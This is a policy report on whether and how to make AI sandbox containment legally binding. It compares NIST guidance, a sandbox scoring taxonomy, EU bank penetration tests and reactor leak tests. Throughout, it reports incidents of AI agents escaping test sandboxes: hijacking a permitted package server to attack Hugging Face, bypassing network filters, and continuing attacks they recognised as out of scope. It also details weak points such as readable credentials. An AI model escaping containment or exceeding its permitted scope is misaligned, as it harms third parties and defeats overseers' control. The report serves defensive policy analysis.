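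EU product law is more flexible. Authorities presume that a product complies if it meets a recognised European standard, but a manufacturer can use another method if it shows that the method also satisfies the law. The AI Act takes this approach for high-risk systems. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that how the Act operates therefore depends partly on whether technical standards are completed.

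Ohio gives companies a legal incentive to follow a security standard but doesn't require them to. Under a 2018 state law, a company sued over a data breach has a defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to one of several listed frameworks, including NIST's catalogue of security controls.

The EU's approach suits containment best. A rule tied to a fixed edition of a standard could oblige developers to keep using software that attackers have since broken, and a defence in court only matters if victims notice the attack and sue. But under the EU's approach, the people who write the standard decide much of what the law requires, and many of the people who understand AI sandboxes work for developers or for firms that sell to them. The regulator should therefore be able to reject a new edition.

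FedRAMP approves cloud services for US government agencies, and its *Incident Response* (2026) shows how a scheme can separate a duty from its details. One of its requirements is a single sentence about writing reports after incidents and learning from them, linked to six controls in NIST's catalogue. In October 2026, less than four months after launching the rules, FedRAMP added two controls to its links.

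To be useful in law, a containment standard needs a defined boundary, measurable requirements and a way to check them. A requirement for "appropriate isolation" has none of these. A requirement that programs in the sandbox can connect only to addresses on an approved list is measurable, and an inspector can check it by trying to connect to other addresses. It still needs a definition of the boundary, because OpenAI's agents got out through a server they had permission to contact.

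### NIST's controls and its guidance for AI agents

NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, contains more than a thousand controls that US federal agencies use to secure their computer systems. Some would transfer easily to a sandbox, such as one that blocks network traffic by default and permits it only by exception. Another requires penetration testing, in which authorised attackers try to break in. Each organisation normally decides how often to test, but a containment regulator could set the frequency itself. The catalogue is also strong on checking, because NIST publishes procedures for assessors.

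The controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue mainly protect an organisation's own information, while containment protects outsiders from a program inside the organisation. NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for a particular use. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed uses, including single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. In October 2026 the only outline available was for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. The project's stated aim is to protect information and users, so the finished overlays might not cover harm to outsiders.

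*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is much closer to a containment standard. The three federal agencies published its ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026. The NSA is the government's electronic intelligence agency and CISA is its cyber-defence agency. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests.

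The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set. The July attack would fit, because OpenAI had told its agents to hack test targets, not Hugging Face. Unlike the state laws' definitions, this one doesn't require a death, an injury or a risk of catastrophe, so legislators could usefully copy most of it.

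A containment rule should not exclude instructed actions, because a barrier has to hold no matter who gave the instruction. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action counts as instructed even if an attacker planted the instruction, for example through text that the agent read.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise operators to limit network access to a strict allowlist and route it through a monitored gateway. They also advise having both people and AI systems attack the controls before operators use them, which amounts to a voluntary breakout test. They would allow AI attackers only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems.

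These practices are too loose to serve as a legal standard. Each operator defines its own boundary, and a test may start once senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, a condition an inspector can't measure. A gateway like OpenAI's package server might also have met these practices if someone was monitoring it.

The requirement for restarts is better. Before resuming after an incident, an operator should verify that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. An inspector could watch the replay and record whether it passed. OpenAI's restart on 7 July would probably have passed this test, but the agents then used a different flaw. The repaired sandbox therefore also needs to be tested with a new attack.

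In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises NIST's guidance for addressing only organisations that train, test or deploy agents. He wants potential victims to monitor the access tokens and service accounts that agents use, because an agent can't write the receiving system's logs. He has a commercial interest in such monitoring, but the July attack supports his argument, since Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI did.

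NIST has continued this work, which is still at an early stage. On 27 October it published ten principles for identifying agents and controlling their access. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles call for minimal, temporary access and records the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all of them.

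NIST also plans new guidance on incidents and logs and a task group on monitoring and containing agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can use several connected services. As of December 2026, US legislators still appeared to have no finished standard for AI test environments to refer to.

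### Levels of attacker and the parts of a sandbox

RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights in 2024. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop, from amateurs at the first to the most capable states at the fifth. TechRadar's earlier article on sandboxes, by the head of the software company Coder, points out that the levels concern theft of weights and don't show whether a sandbox would contain an agent.

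A containment standard could still use RAND's method by grading sandboxes according to the models they have to hold, so that a more capable model would automatically need a stronger sandbox. But security specialists have decades of experience with spies and criminals, whereas a new model's hacking ability is often what the test is meant to measure. Developers would have to choose the grade before knowing the result, so they should assume the new model is a level above the previous one.

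The academic framework by Singh and colleagues is better at defining a boundary. It treats a sandbox as an experiment with eight parts: the system under test, its environment, the boundary, the inputs testers control, the monitors, the means of intervening, the records and the remaining risk. In their warehouse example, a robot works behind guards and is connected to a separate section of the network. A safety relay stops it if it presses too hard. The testers list contact with people as an untested risk.

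Under the same list, a developer running a hacking test would have to state whether the package server is inside the boundary and what risk remains if an agent takes it over. Singh and colleagues provide a method for judging evidence, but a regulator would still have to decide how much isolation is enough.

### Scoring a simple sandbox

The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, published in March 2026, comes closest to providing pass marks. It rates seven layers of protection from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means no protection, and 1 means a limit that the agent can ignore. At 2, a separate program enforces the limit, but the operator can change it. At 3, the operating system's kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session. At 4, hardware enforces the limit, or the thing an agent might misuse is absent, as in a sandbox with no network connection.

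Suppose the agent that draws weather charts runs in the following sandbox, with a package server that can reach the internet.

| Layer | What this sandbox has | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | An ordinary container | 2 |
| Computing resources | The host's kernel caps processor time and memory | 3 |
| Files | The agent sees only the project folder | 2 |
| Network | A separate gateway's kernel blocks everything except the package server | 3 |
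| Passwords and keys | The agent can read the package server's password | 1 |
| Control of the agent's actions | Nothing | None |
| Records | Another machine logs every command | 2 |

The file protection would normally score 3, but it depends on the container, so it can't score higher than the container does. The password scores 1 because *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a blog post by georgebuilds, gives E2B, a commercial sandbox, that score for the same weakness.

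The taxonomy then uses fixed rules to rate seven threats. For instance, it counts an agent's movement to other systems as addressed if separation from the host and from the network each score at least 2. This sandbox scores 2 and 3, so it meets that rule. The taxonomy also rates malicious packages and attacks that exhaust the host's resources as addressed. It rates data theft, destructive actions, lasting changes and escape from the container as partly addressed.

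These ratings are too favourable because the taxonomy measures how hard it is to bypass the network filter and ignores what the permitted server can do. An agent that took over the package server could use it to attack other systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Coder's chief executive gave OpenAI's network a 2, which would also have met that part of the rule.

If the tester completely disconnects the sandbox from the network, the network score rises to 4, but none of the seven ratings changes because the rules require only a 2. According to the taxonomy's checklist, this step eliminates both data theft and movement to other systems. Yet under its rating rule, data theft is still only partly addressed, because the agent can read a password even though it no longer has anywhere to use it.

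A regulator could correct this by requiring a network score of 4 for the most dangerous tests and by treating every server an agent can contact as part of the sandbox. The scores would still describe a sandbox more precisely than the phrase "highly isolated" does.

The taxonomy includes a program that tests these scores from inside the sandbox. One of its checks tries to contact well-known public addresses, which could have revealed the connection left open in Anthropic's tests. The program can't detect monitoring that runs outside the sandbox, and it sometimes misidentifies a virtual machine as an unprotected computer.

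Coder's chief executive says that nearly all the taxonomy's product scores came from documentation rather than hands-on tests. He also points out that the taxonomy lacks a layer for what happens after an escape and a score for how quickly an alarm reaches a person. OpenAI could have scored well for its logs and still taken eleven days to notice its agents. The taxonomy is unsuitable as a legal standard in its present form because of these gaps and because its author released it for community review.

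### What records should an evaluator keep?

Even a good standard doesn't help inspectors much if nobody can show later how a test was set up. A commentary in SC Media recommends a dated record of every run that includes:

- the version of the test environment and the software around it;
- the network access that was actually in effect;
- the permitted targets;
- the model and the safeguards in use;
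- whether other customers shared the environment;
- a reference number for the stored evidence.

A contract that promises isolation can't replace a record of which runs had internet access, because the record matters most when the promise turns out to be false. With such records, Anthropic could have looked up those runs instead of relying on AI agents to search transcripts.

The commentary also suggests that an evaluator should notify every customer whose tests used a faulty configuration, even if the fault was discovered during someone else's test. Customers could also ask the evaluator to check their past runs. This would especially help smaller customers, which may not be close enough to evaluators to hear about such faults informally.

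After an incident, the federal practices call for keeping much more. National Law Review lists the model's weights, the test environment, network logs and blocked actions, to the extent that investigators need them, along with time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs. It warns that keeping all this could conflict with a company's data-retention and privacy obligations, a conflict that lawyers should settle before an incident. A law should also set a minimum storage period. A year would be more sensible than three months, because the earliest Claude incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

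### What developers promise in their own frameworks

Until a standard exists, the state laws can mainly enforce what developers have promised in their own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median for risk reduction, which includes containment, was 21 per cent.

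The study defines containment measures as security controls that prevent theft of a model or stop it from copying itself out. A developer could therefore score well on containment without promising to isolate its hacking tests. For loss of control more generally, the study found that companies mostly described open research questions instead of specific measures. Companies also used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, which would make a breach hard to prove in court.

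Stelling and colleagues assessed only written commitments, so low scores don't prove poor practice. They also had to make subjective judgements, and some companies have since changed their frameworks. A company that adopted its competitors' strongest commitment on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could make much better commitments now.

Anthropic's newer safety roadmap lists network allowlists and preventing accidental internet exposure among its security goals, according to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. These goals are directly relevant to the company's incidents, but they are weaker than a commitment not to start a test until the controls work.

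Prabhakar and colleagues propose comparing national AI policies by scoring them on each criterion and linking each score to the specific provision that supports it. They record legal force separately from detail because voluntary guidance may explain a practice better than a law does but carry no penalty. For example, the voluntary federal practices describe test environments in far more detail than the binding state laws do. Their method assesses written policy, so a good score wouldn't show that developers had followed the rules.

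### Compulsory attacks on financial firms

The closest working precedent for a mandatory breakout test comes from finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires important financial firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing". Testers study which criminals or hostile states are likely to target the firm, then imitate their methods against the systems it uses every day. The table compares these tests with the leak tests that US law requires for the buildings around nuclear reactors.

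| Question | Financial firms under DORA | US reactor containment buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Who undergoes the test? | Firms that authorities select for their importance and technological risk, such as major banks and clearing houses | Water-cooled power reactors |
| How often? | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval | Before operation begins, then at intervals that depend on earlier results and can reach 15 years for the whole building |
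| Who carries it out? | Qualified outside testers, or approved staff at some firms, which must hire outsiders for every third test | The plant's operator, under the regulator's rules |
| Who sees the results? | The firm and the authorities, with no general duty to publish | The operator and the regulator |
| What must follow? | A plan to repair the weaknesses | Repairs and a successful retest if leakage exceeds the limit |

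The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use outside testers. Testers need insurance and proven expertise, and the authority must approve what the test covers. The active attack phase of the test lasts at least twelve weeks.

Afterwards, the authority receives a summary of the findings and the repair plan. It then issues a document confirming that the test followed the rules, but not that the firm is secure. Other authorities can rely on this document.

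Only a small group inside the firm knows about the attack, so the test also measures whether the firm's defenders notice and respond. This would be valuable for AI developers because an unannounced attack could have revealed that OpenAI's on-call staff would let a run continue after an alert, which a test of the sandbox alone would not have shown.

DORA also shows how voluntary guidance can become law. The European Central Bank and national central banks introduced TIBER-EU, a voluntary testing scheme, in 2018, and the EU later based DORA's binding tests on it. The federal practices of October 2026 could also become law, preferably in less than the nearly seven years the process took in finance.

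The comparison with AI has limits. Attackers can work on a bank's live systems because they are trained people who can stop when they risk doing damage, whereas a model trying to leave a sandbox may not stop. Testing every three years would also be far too infrequent for AI, because much more capable models arrive within months.

DORA's testers can study the groups that already attack banks, but a sandbox has to contain new models whose methods nobody has seen. Financial authorities also had existing powers over the firms and experience supervising them, whereas a new AI regulator would need time to hire people who could judge a test.

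### Leak tests for reactor buildings

A reactor's containment building is supposed to keep radioactive material inside after an accident. To test the whole building, operators pump in air until the pressure matches the calculated peak for the worst accident in the plant's design, then measure how much leaks out. The leakage limit is typically a fraction of a per cent of the air per day. Operators test hatches, cable openings and valves separately.

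These smaller tests find most potential leaks, which is a good reason to test every permitted path of a sandbox separately. The nine sandbox faults that Nguyen reported also support this, because all of them were in what the host shared with the container.

Unlike air leaking from a building, an AI model can search for a way out. Engineers can calculate the highest pressure the building is likely to face, and a leak rate measured today is a reasonable guide to next year's, but nobody can calculate the strongest attack that a future model will devise. Anthropic reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and that more capable models are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. A small air leak may also be harmless, whereas an agent that finds a way out of a sandbox can tell hundreds of others. A containment rule could therefore adopt the requirement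 to repair and retest a failed barrier before reusing it, but not the long intervals between tests or the idea of an acceptable leak.

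## Should containment rules be legally binding?

A containment measure is worth making compulsory only if it would work. The table assesses whether each of four measures would have worked against the three causes of the 2026 escapes. The assessments are this report's own, based on the published accounts, and assume that everyone involved would have obeyed the rules.

| Measure | Unknown flaw in the package server (OpenAI, July) | Connection left open by mistake (Claude models) | Internet access allowed on purpose (AISI) |
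|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from direct and indirect connections, with a check before each test | Probably prevented | Probably prevented | Probably prevented, if the rule covered government bodies |
| Breakout test | Probably prevented, if the attackers had a budget close to the real test's | Prevented only if the attackers tried the settings actually in use | Not affected |
| Ban on closed-source components | Probably not affected | Not affected | Not affected |
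| Duty to report escapes | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected |

Isolation does best because it removes the route out, so it doesn't depend on anyone finding the flaws in that route first. A breakout test could have missed the open connection in the Claude tests if the testers had attacked a correctly configured copy. An open-source package server would have had the same path to the internet as Artifactory, as well as its own flaws.

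Reporting would have come too late each time. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over its package server. A law requiring a report within 72 hours would have set the deadline at 8 July, the day agents got online again. Reports do help other developers, though. Anthropic searched its old test runs only after OpenAI's disclosure.

None of the four measures would have stopped an escape already under way. That requires someone who is watching the test and can halt it. Zack Korman, whose startup oversees AI agents, told TIME that failing to watch a cybersecurity evaluation is "irresponsible" (quoted in Saunders, *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam*). Korman has a commercial interest in this view, but OpenAI's eleven-day delay supports it.

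The table relies on hindsight, and the next escape may have a different cause. Developers could also isolate their tests now without any law. The case for binding rules therefore depends on reasons to think that some won't, or won't keep doing so when it becomes inconvenient.

### Outsiders bear the harm

Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI built its sandbox, and neither did the owners of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's malicious package. A developer that skips a precaution saves money, but much of the risk falls on outsiders. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) concludes that Congress should set legally enforceable standards because the companies now making these decisions have the greatest commercial incentive to move quickly. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice brief, Toh (2026)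 asks for safeguards on risky internal uses of advanced models as well as on public releases.

Some conservatives share part of this view. An article in The National Interest (2026) objects to AI leaders who talk as if they had no control over their products. People lowered the safety limits for OpenAI's test, designed the sandbox and gave the agents a tool that could reach the internet. The article calls each of those decisions reviewable and preventable.

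The most credible reply comes from Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the main victim. He told Politico in September that the legal system for cyberattacks already works well and mostly needs to be enforced and adapted to AI. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026), a conservative commentary in Townhall, uses his remarks to argue against a new AI bureaucracy. But Delangue is less opposed to legal force than the commentary suggests, since he has also called for meaningful penalties for AI cyberattacks.

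His argument works better for deliberate attacks than for escapes. An op-ed from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu points out that a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. When an agent escapes, however, the question of intent makes the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act hard to use, and prosecutors can act only after the damage is done.

### Competition rewards cutting corners

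Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told Gold that competitive pressure leaves companies little incentive to adopt safety controls voluntarily, and called this "the fundamental dilemma". *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company would prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone might lose permanently, so they all press ahead.

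Good intentions haven't solved this problem. MacCarthy and Beier recount that OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 because they feared Google would neglect safety. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if the technology was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

Market pressure is a limited substitute for binding rules because customers can't inspect a developer's test environment. They can't reward a good one, and they learn about a bad one only after an escape. They may then take their business elsewhere. After the July attack, Jake Williams, a security specialist at IANS Research, asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again.

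A law removes the dilemma only if its penalties are large enough. A developer that cares only about money will break a rule if the saving exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If that chance is one in ten, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation deters only violations that save less than $100,000. A few days' lead over a rival could be worth far more. Lawsuits and bad publicity also deter violations, but a binding rule with a weak penalty would leave much of the incentive to break it.

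The largest developers' requests are consistent with the dilemma. A company has good reason to ask for a law if it would accept a costly rule only if its rivals had to follow it too. In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and dropped its opposition to four California bills, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the industry to pace its work on AI capabilities until control technology catches up.

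### How well have voluntary promises held?

A company is most likely to withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it would hurt its business. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links the company's safeguards to the abilities of its models, and the company had pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

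This change can reasonably be defended, because a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had also argued that companies should publish early, imperfect commitments and keep revising them, as they do with software. Anthropic made its revision openly. But revision can weaken a commitment as easily as improve it, and competition led Anthropic to weaken the one that would have been hardest for it to keep. Only a rule that also bound Anthropic's rivals would have removed the reason for the change.

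The pauses after the escapes are better evidence for voluntary action. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. No regulator had ordered either company to stop, and both gave up valuable time.

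But the pauses came after the damage, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A regulator could have set conditions for the August restart, such as requiring the repaired environment to withstand a test attack. It is hard to say whether such a test would have exposed the faulty filter.

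The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the broadest voluntary commitment. Six executives signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The leaders of Microsoft, Amazon and several other companies attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

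The one-page text has four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The internal controls should ensure, among other things, that models don't hack or access technical systems unintentionally, but the text doesn't specify how to achieve this containment goal. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

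Trump called the Accord "morally binding". In ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*, he says he is seeing "tremendous self-policing" from companies that understand they have to do it. The administration therefore holds that developers should police themselves for now, although the Accord allows for turning the measures into law later. Huang endorsed this arrangement by signing, but that doesn't show he would oppose a statute. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, and both support federal rules.

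The companies that signed the Accord had agreed on a timetable by 3 December. They agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for their controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. The companies agreed on these dates nine weeks after signing, much faster than Congress has moved. But they write the minimum standards themselves and face no legal penalty for missing a date.

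The administration decided not to publish its framework for voluntary government testing, including the criteria and the list of companies involved. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some test details must stay secret, but argues that outsiders can't trust a verdict without knowing who the evaluators are or what criteria they use. Making the testing compulsory wouldn't fix that, so a binding rule would also have to require the government to publish the criteria.

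### Technical rules age, and passes can mislead

Karnofsky warned in 2024 that early regulation could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, because AI risk management was still at an early stage and might take decades to mature. The warning applies much less to rules requiring basic isolation than to a statute that names a product or a particular type of sandbox. Babcock and colleagues recommended layered and dissimilar barriers in 2017, and developers still lacked them in 2026. Checking whether a web page loads from inside the sandbox won't become obsolete soon either. A legislature can put such lasting requirements in the statute and leave the rest to a standard that a regulator can update.

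False assurance is a harder problem, because an official pass could lead a developer to relax its monitoring and the public to believe that a sandbox can hold any future model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much from a test about anything outside its specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that evaluations become less accurate as their scope widens from one model to groups of agents.

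A voluntary audit can mislead in the same way, and a company is free to advertise the result. The sensible response is to require the test but limit what a pass permits. Rules could still require a developer that passes to isolate its most dangerous tests and monitor them in real time. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, says outside testers can't change how companies behave without other tools to back them up (*CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

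### Do large firms gain from the cost of compliance?

AI Central argues that only large laboratories can afford the legal and compliance departments needed for duties of care, audits and resident evaluators, and it suspects that this suits the companies asking for regulation. Townhall likewise fears an oligopoly that would crush open-source models, and a September paper co-written by Bogen warns of "regulatory moats", or rules that protect established companies from new competitors. These critics can point to OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act as an example of a large company backing rules that would be more expensive for its smaller rivals.

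Fixed compliance costs would take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If isolation, breakout tests and audits cost $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1 per cent of it on them, and one with $10 billion would spend 0.05 per cent. But a rule can exempt small firms, as the state laws do for most of their duties. It can also apply only to dangerous tests, so that a startup building a customer-service agent pays nothing. Size alone shouldn't exempt a company from basic isolation, because a small company that tests a highly capable hacking model without safeguards can harm outsiders as badly as a large one.

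AI Central also says that developers of open-weight models have no central organisation in which an evaluator could sit. This is true of some volunteer projects but not of companies such as OpenAI, which has published an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B. A containment rule could cover such a company's tests before release, but it couldn't confine the model afterwards, because anyone could download the weights and run them elsewhere.

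### Who would do the testing?

There may not be enough qualified people to enforce a demanding rule. TechRadar's *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, by the chief technology officer of the IT company Advania UK, attributes three of the summer's four known breakouts to environments from one evaluator, Irregular. In his view, the industry depends on a small, overstretched group of specialists. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that companies own nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Independent researchers often rely on those companies for computing.

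NPR adds that evaluators have little bargaining power with the developers they assess and may have conflicts of interest. If a law required hundreds of breakout tests next year, many would probably be superficial, and some would go to firms that depend on the developer for future work.

Supporters can answer that a legal duty would give people a reason to train as testers by creating steady demand for them. The EU's compulsory test attacks on banks grew out of a voluntary scheme that had years to build up a supply of testers, and a gradual start would help here too. An isolation rule could come first, because an inspector needs little specialist knowledge to check that a cable is unplugged or that a sandbox can't load a web page. Breakout tests could begin with the few developers whose models are most capable at hacking. A shortage of testers is therefore a strong argument for phasing in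 the test rule, but a much weaker one against binding rules in general.

### Penalties and disclosure

Fining companies for every escape they find would give them a reason not to look. Anthropic searched its old test runs for escapes without being legally required to. Its lawyers might have advised against the search if each escape it found could have cost the company $1 million.

Voluntary disclosure has problems of its own. The Advania executive observes that the laboratories chose when to release the summer's reports, and that each disclosure increased the pressure on the others to disclose. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI says that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and calls for mandatory incident reporting. OpenAI's silence about the May attack on the Ruby registry supports his view.

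Both concerns support the same design as for breakout tests, with penalties for concealment and missing safeguards but no fine for an escape that the developer reports promptly. A company with a sound sandbox then has little to fear from looking for escapes. A company that broke the isolation rule still has a reason to hide an escape, so the penalty for hiding it must exceed the penalty for breaking the rule.

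### Foreign rivals

American rules can't bind a laboratory in China. Hatheway writes that fear of falling behind China has shaped US policy, and that the administration's stated aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms of the Accord as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

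This objection is strong against a unilateral pause, which could delay development by months. It is much weaker against containment, because a developer can keep training and releasing models while it isolates a limited set of dangerous tests. Poor containment also causes delays, as OpenAI's pauses showed. A domestic rule would still protect Americans from American laboratories, which were responsible for most of the known escapes of 2026. It would not protect them from an agent that escaped from a laboratory abroad, so governments would also need an agreement with the countries concerned.

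### Is hype producing the wrong rules?

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, supports regulation but thinks the debate is heading towards the wrong kind. She describes three reactions to the Hugging Face attack. Enthusiasts admired the models' capability, people worried about human extinction were frightened by it, and others blamed OpenAI for running a test badly. Klonick mostly agrees with the last group.

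She reads OpenAI's account of the attack as both an apology and an advertisement, because it made the models sound powerful enough to break out of anything. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. Legislators who accept those claims will favor a kill switch, a remedy for a machine that is too powerful. A kill switch wouldn't address a company that disabled its safeguards, set up its containment badly and exposed a third party to harm without outside oversight.

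Klonick would instead require incident reports, independent audits of containment and testing, liability for harm to third parties, and security standards for internal red-teaming. She also warns that a bad rule is hard to replace. Website cookie notices, for example, have survived even though people know they achieve little.

Several security specialists agree with her about the cause. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the attack "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Williams says that a company reporting that a model escaped its sandbox may be admitting that it built the sandbox wrong. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* describes a major security failure that OpenAI turned into a publicity opportunity, but maintains that the implications are real and extend beyond one model or company.

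Klonick wrote in July, about four weeks before METR published its investigation. Her conclusion that "someone left the door open" now looks too simple, because many of the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and carried on anyway. Her remedies don't depend on that diagnosis, though, because audited containment is more important when a model is more capable and less obedient.

AI Central takes the complaint further. It points out that the Senate's draft duty of care, OpenAI's proposals and Amodei's plan for resident evaluators all fail to address how sandboxes are designed and how capability tests are run, and infers that preventing the next escape isn't their main purpose. The proposals do have this gap, but the inference about motive is speculation. The drafters could add a sentence extending a general duty or an outside evaluator's role to test environments.

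### Doubts about a drug-style approval system

The strictest kind of rule would forbid a dangerous test until a regulator had approved the sandbox. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approval regulation. The company must run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new medicines this way.

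Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the model suits frontier AI if legislators simply copy it. Drug regulation relies on conditions that took decades to develop:

- The regulator can identify the product, which is usually a molecule.
- Scientists know most of the ways a drug can cause harm, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often each happens.
- Companies register their trials, so the regulator knows that testing is taking place.
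- Selling an unapproved medicine on a large scale without anyone noticing is difficult.

AI products are hard to define, and many companies and users share in developing and running them. Some harms are so uncertain that nobody can assign them a probability. Harm may also spread from one system to others.

Some of these doubts are weaker when the regulator approves a sandbox rather than a model. A sandbox's parts and connections can be listed, and its main failure is easy to define: something inside affects something outside without permission. But developers test in private, so a regulator may never learn about an unapproved test. Serious escapes may also be too rare to measure, and engineers change a sandbox far more often than a company changes a drug's formula.

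Carpenter and Ezell also explain why approval systems can work well. A company that needs permission tests more than it otherwise would, and one that expects to seek approval again has a reason to behave well now. Frontier developers build new models every few months, so they would soon need the same regulator's approval again. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work better in an industry with few firms. Frontier AI is such an industry, but this argument is unlikely to reassure critics who fear an oligopoly.

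Developers could also challenge an approval rule in court. *Governing AI R&D*, a 2025 analysis of possible legal challenges to limits on AI research in the United States, concludes that approval rules may raise questions of procedural due process, the right to a fair procedure before the government takes something away. According to the paper, AI regulation is unlikely to violate substantive due process, which limits what the government may do even with a fair procedure. Published criteria, written reasons for each refusal and a quick appeal would therefore make an approval rule easier to defend.

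Requiring prior approval for most tests would be slow and would overwhelm a new agency. It makes more sense for the few tests that need a live internet connection.

### Middle courses

Legislators have more options than a voluntary pledge or an approval system. Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval regulation already operates alongside liability and other forms of control in many fields. Four less demanding options differ considerably in what they require of the government.

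| Option | What the developer must do | What it asks of a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| General duty, with standards as evidence | Take reasonable steps to contain its models | Engineers who can approve standards and judge other methods |
| Liability for escapes | Pay for the damage | Very little, because victims and courts do most of the work |
| Protected incident reporting | Report escapes and near misses promptly | A confidential channel, analysts who can sort reports, and power to warn others |
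| Conditions on government contracts | Meet containment terms in order to sell to the government | Officials who can write the terms and check compliance |

A general duty could work like EU product law, where following a recognised standard is one way to comply but not the only one. The regulator would need the power to inspect sandboxes in advance, or it might discover a bad one only after an escape.

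Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests in Fortune (2026) that AI oversight could borrow methods from other industries. Major banks have "resident examiners", teams of regulators who work inside their offices. A similar team at a frontier laboratory could look at test environments before anything went wrong. She also mentions the safety levels of biological laboratories, which require more protection for more dangerous material. Resident teams would be expensive and might adopt the company's point of view over time, but there are so few frontier developers that a government could afford them.

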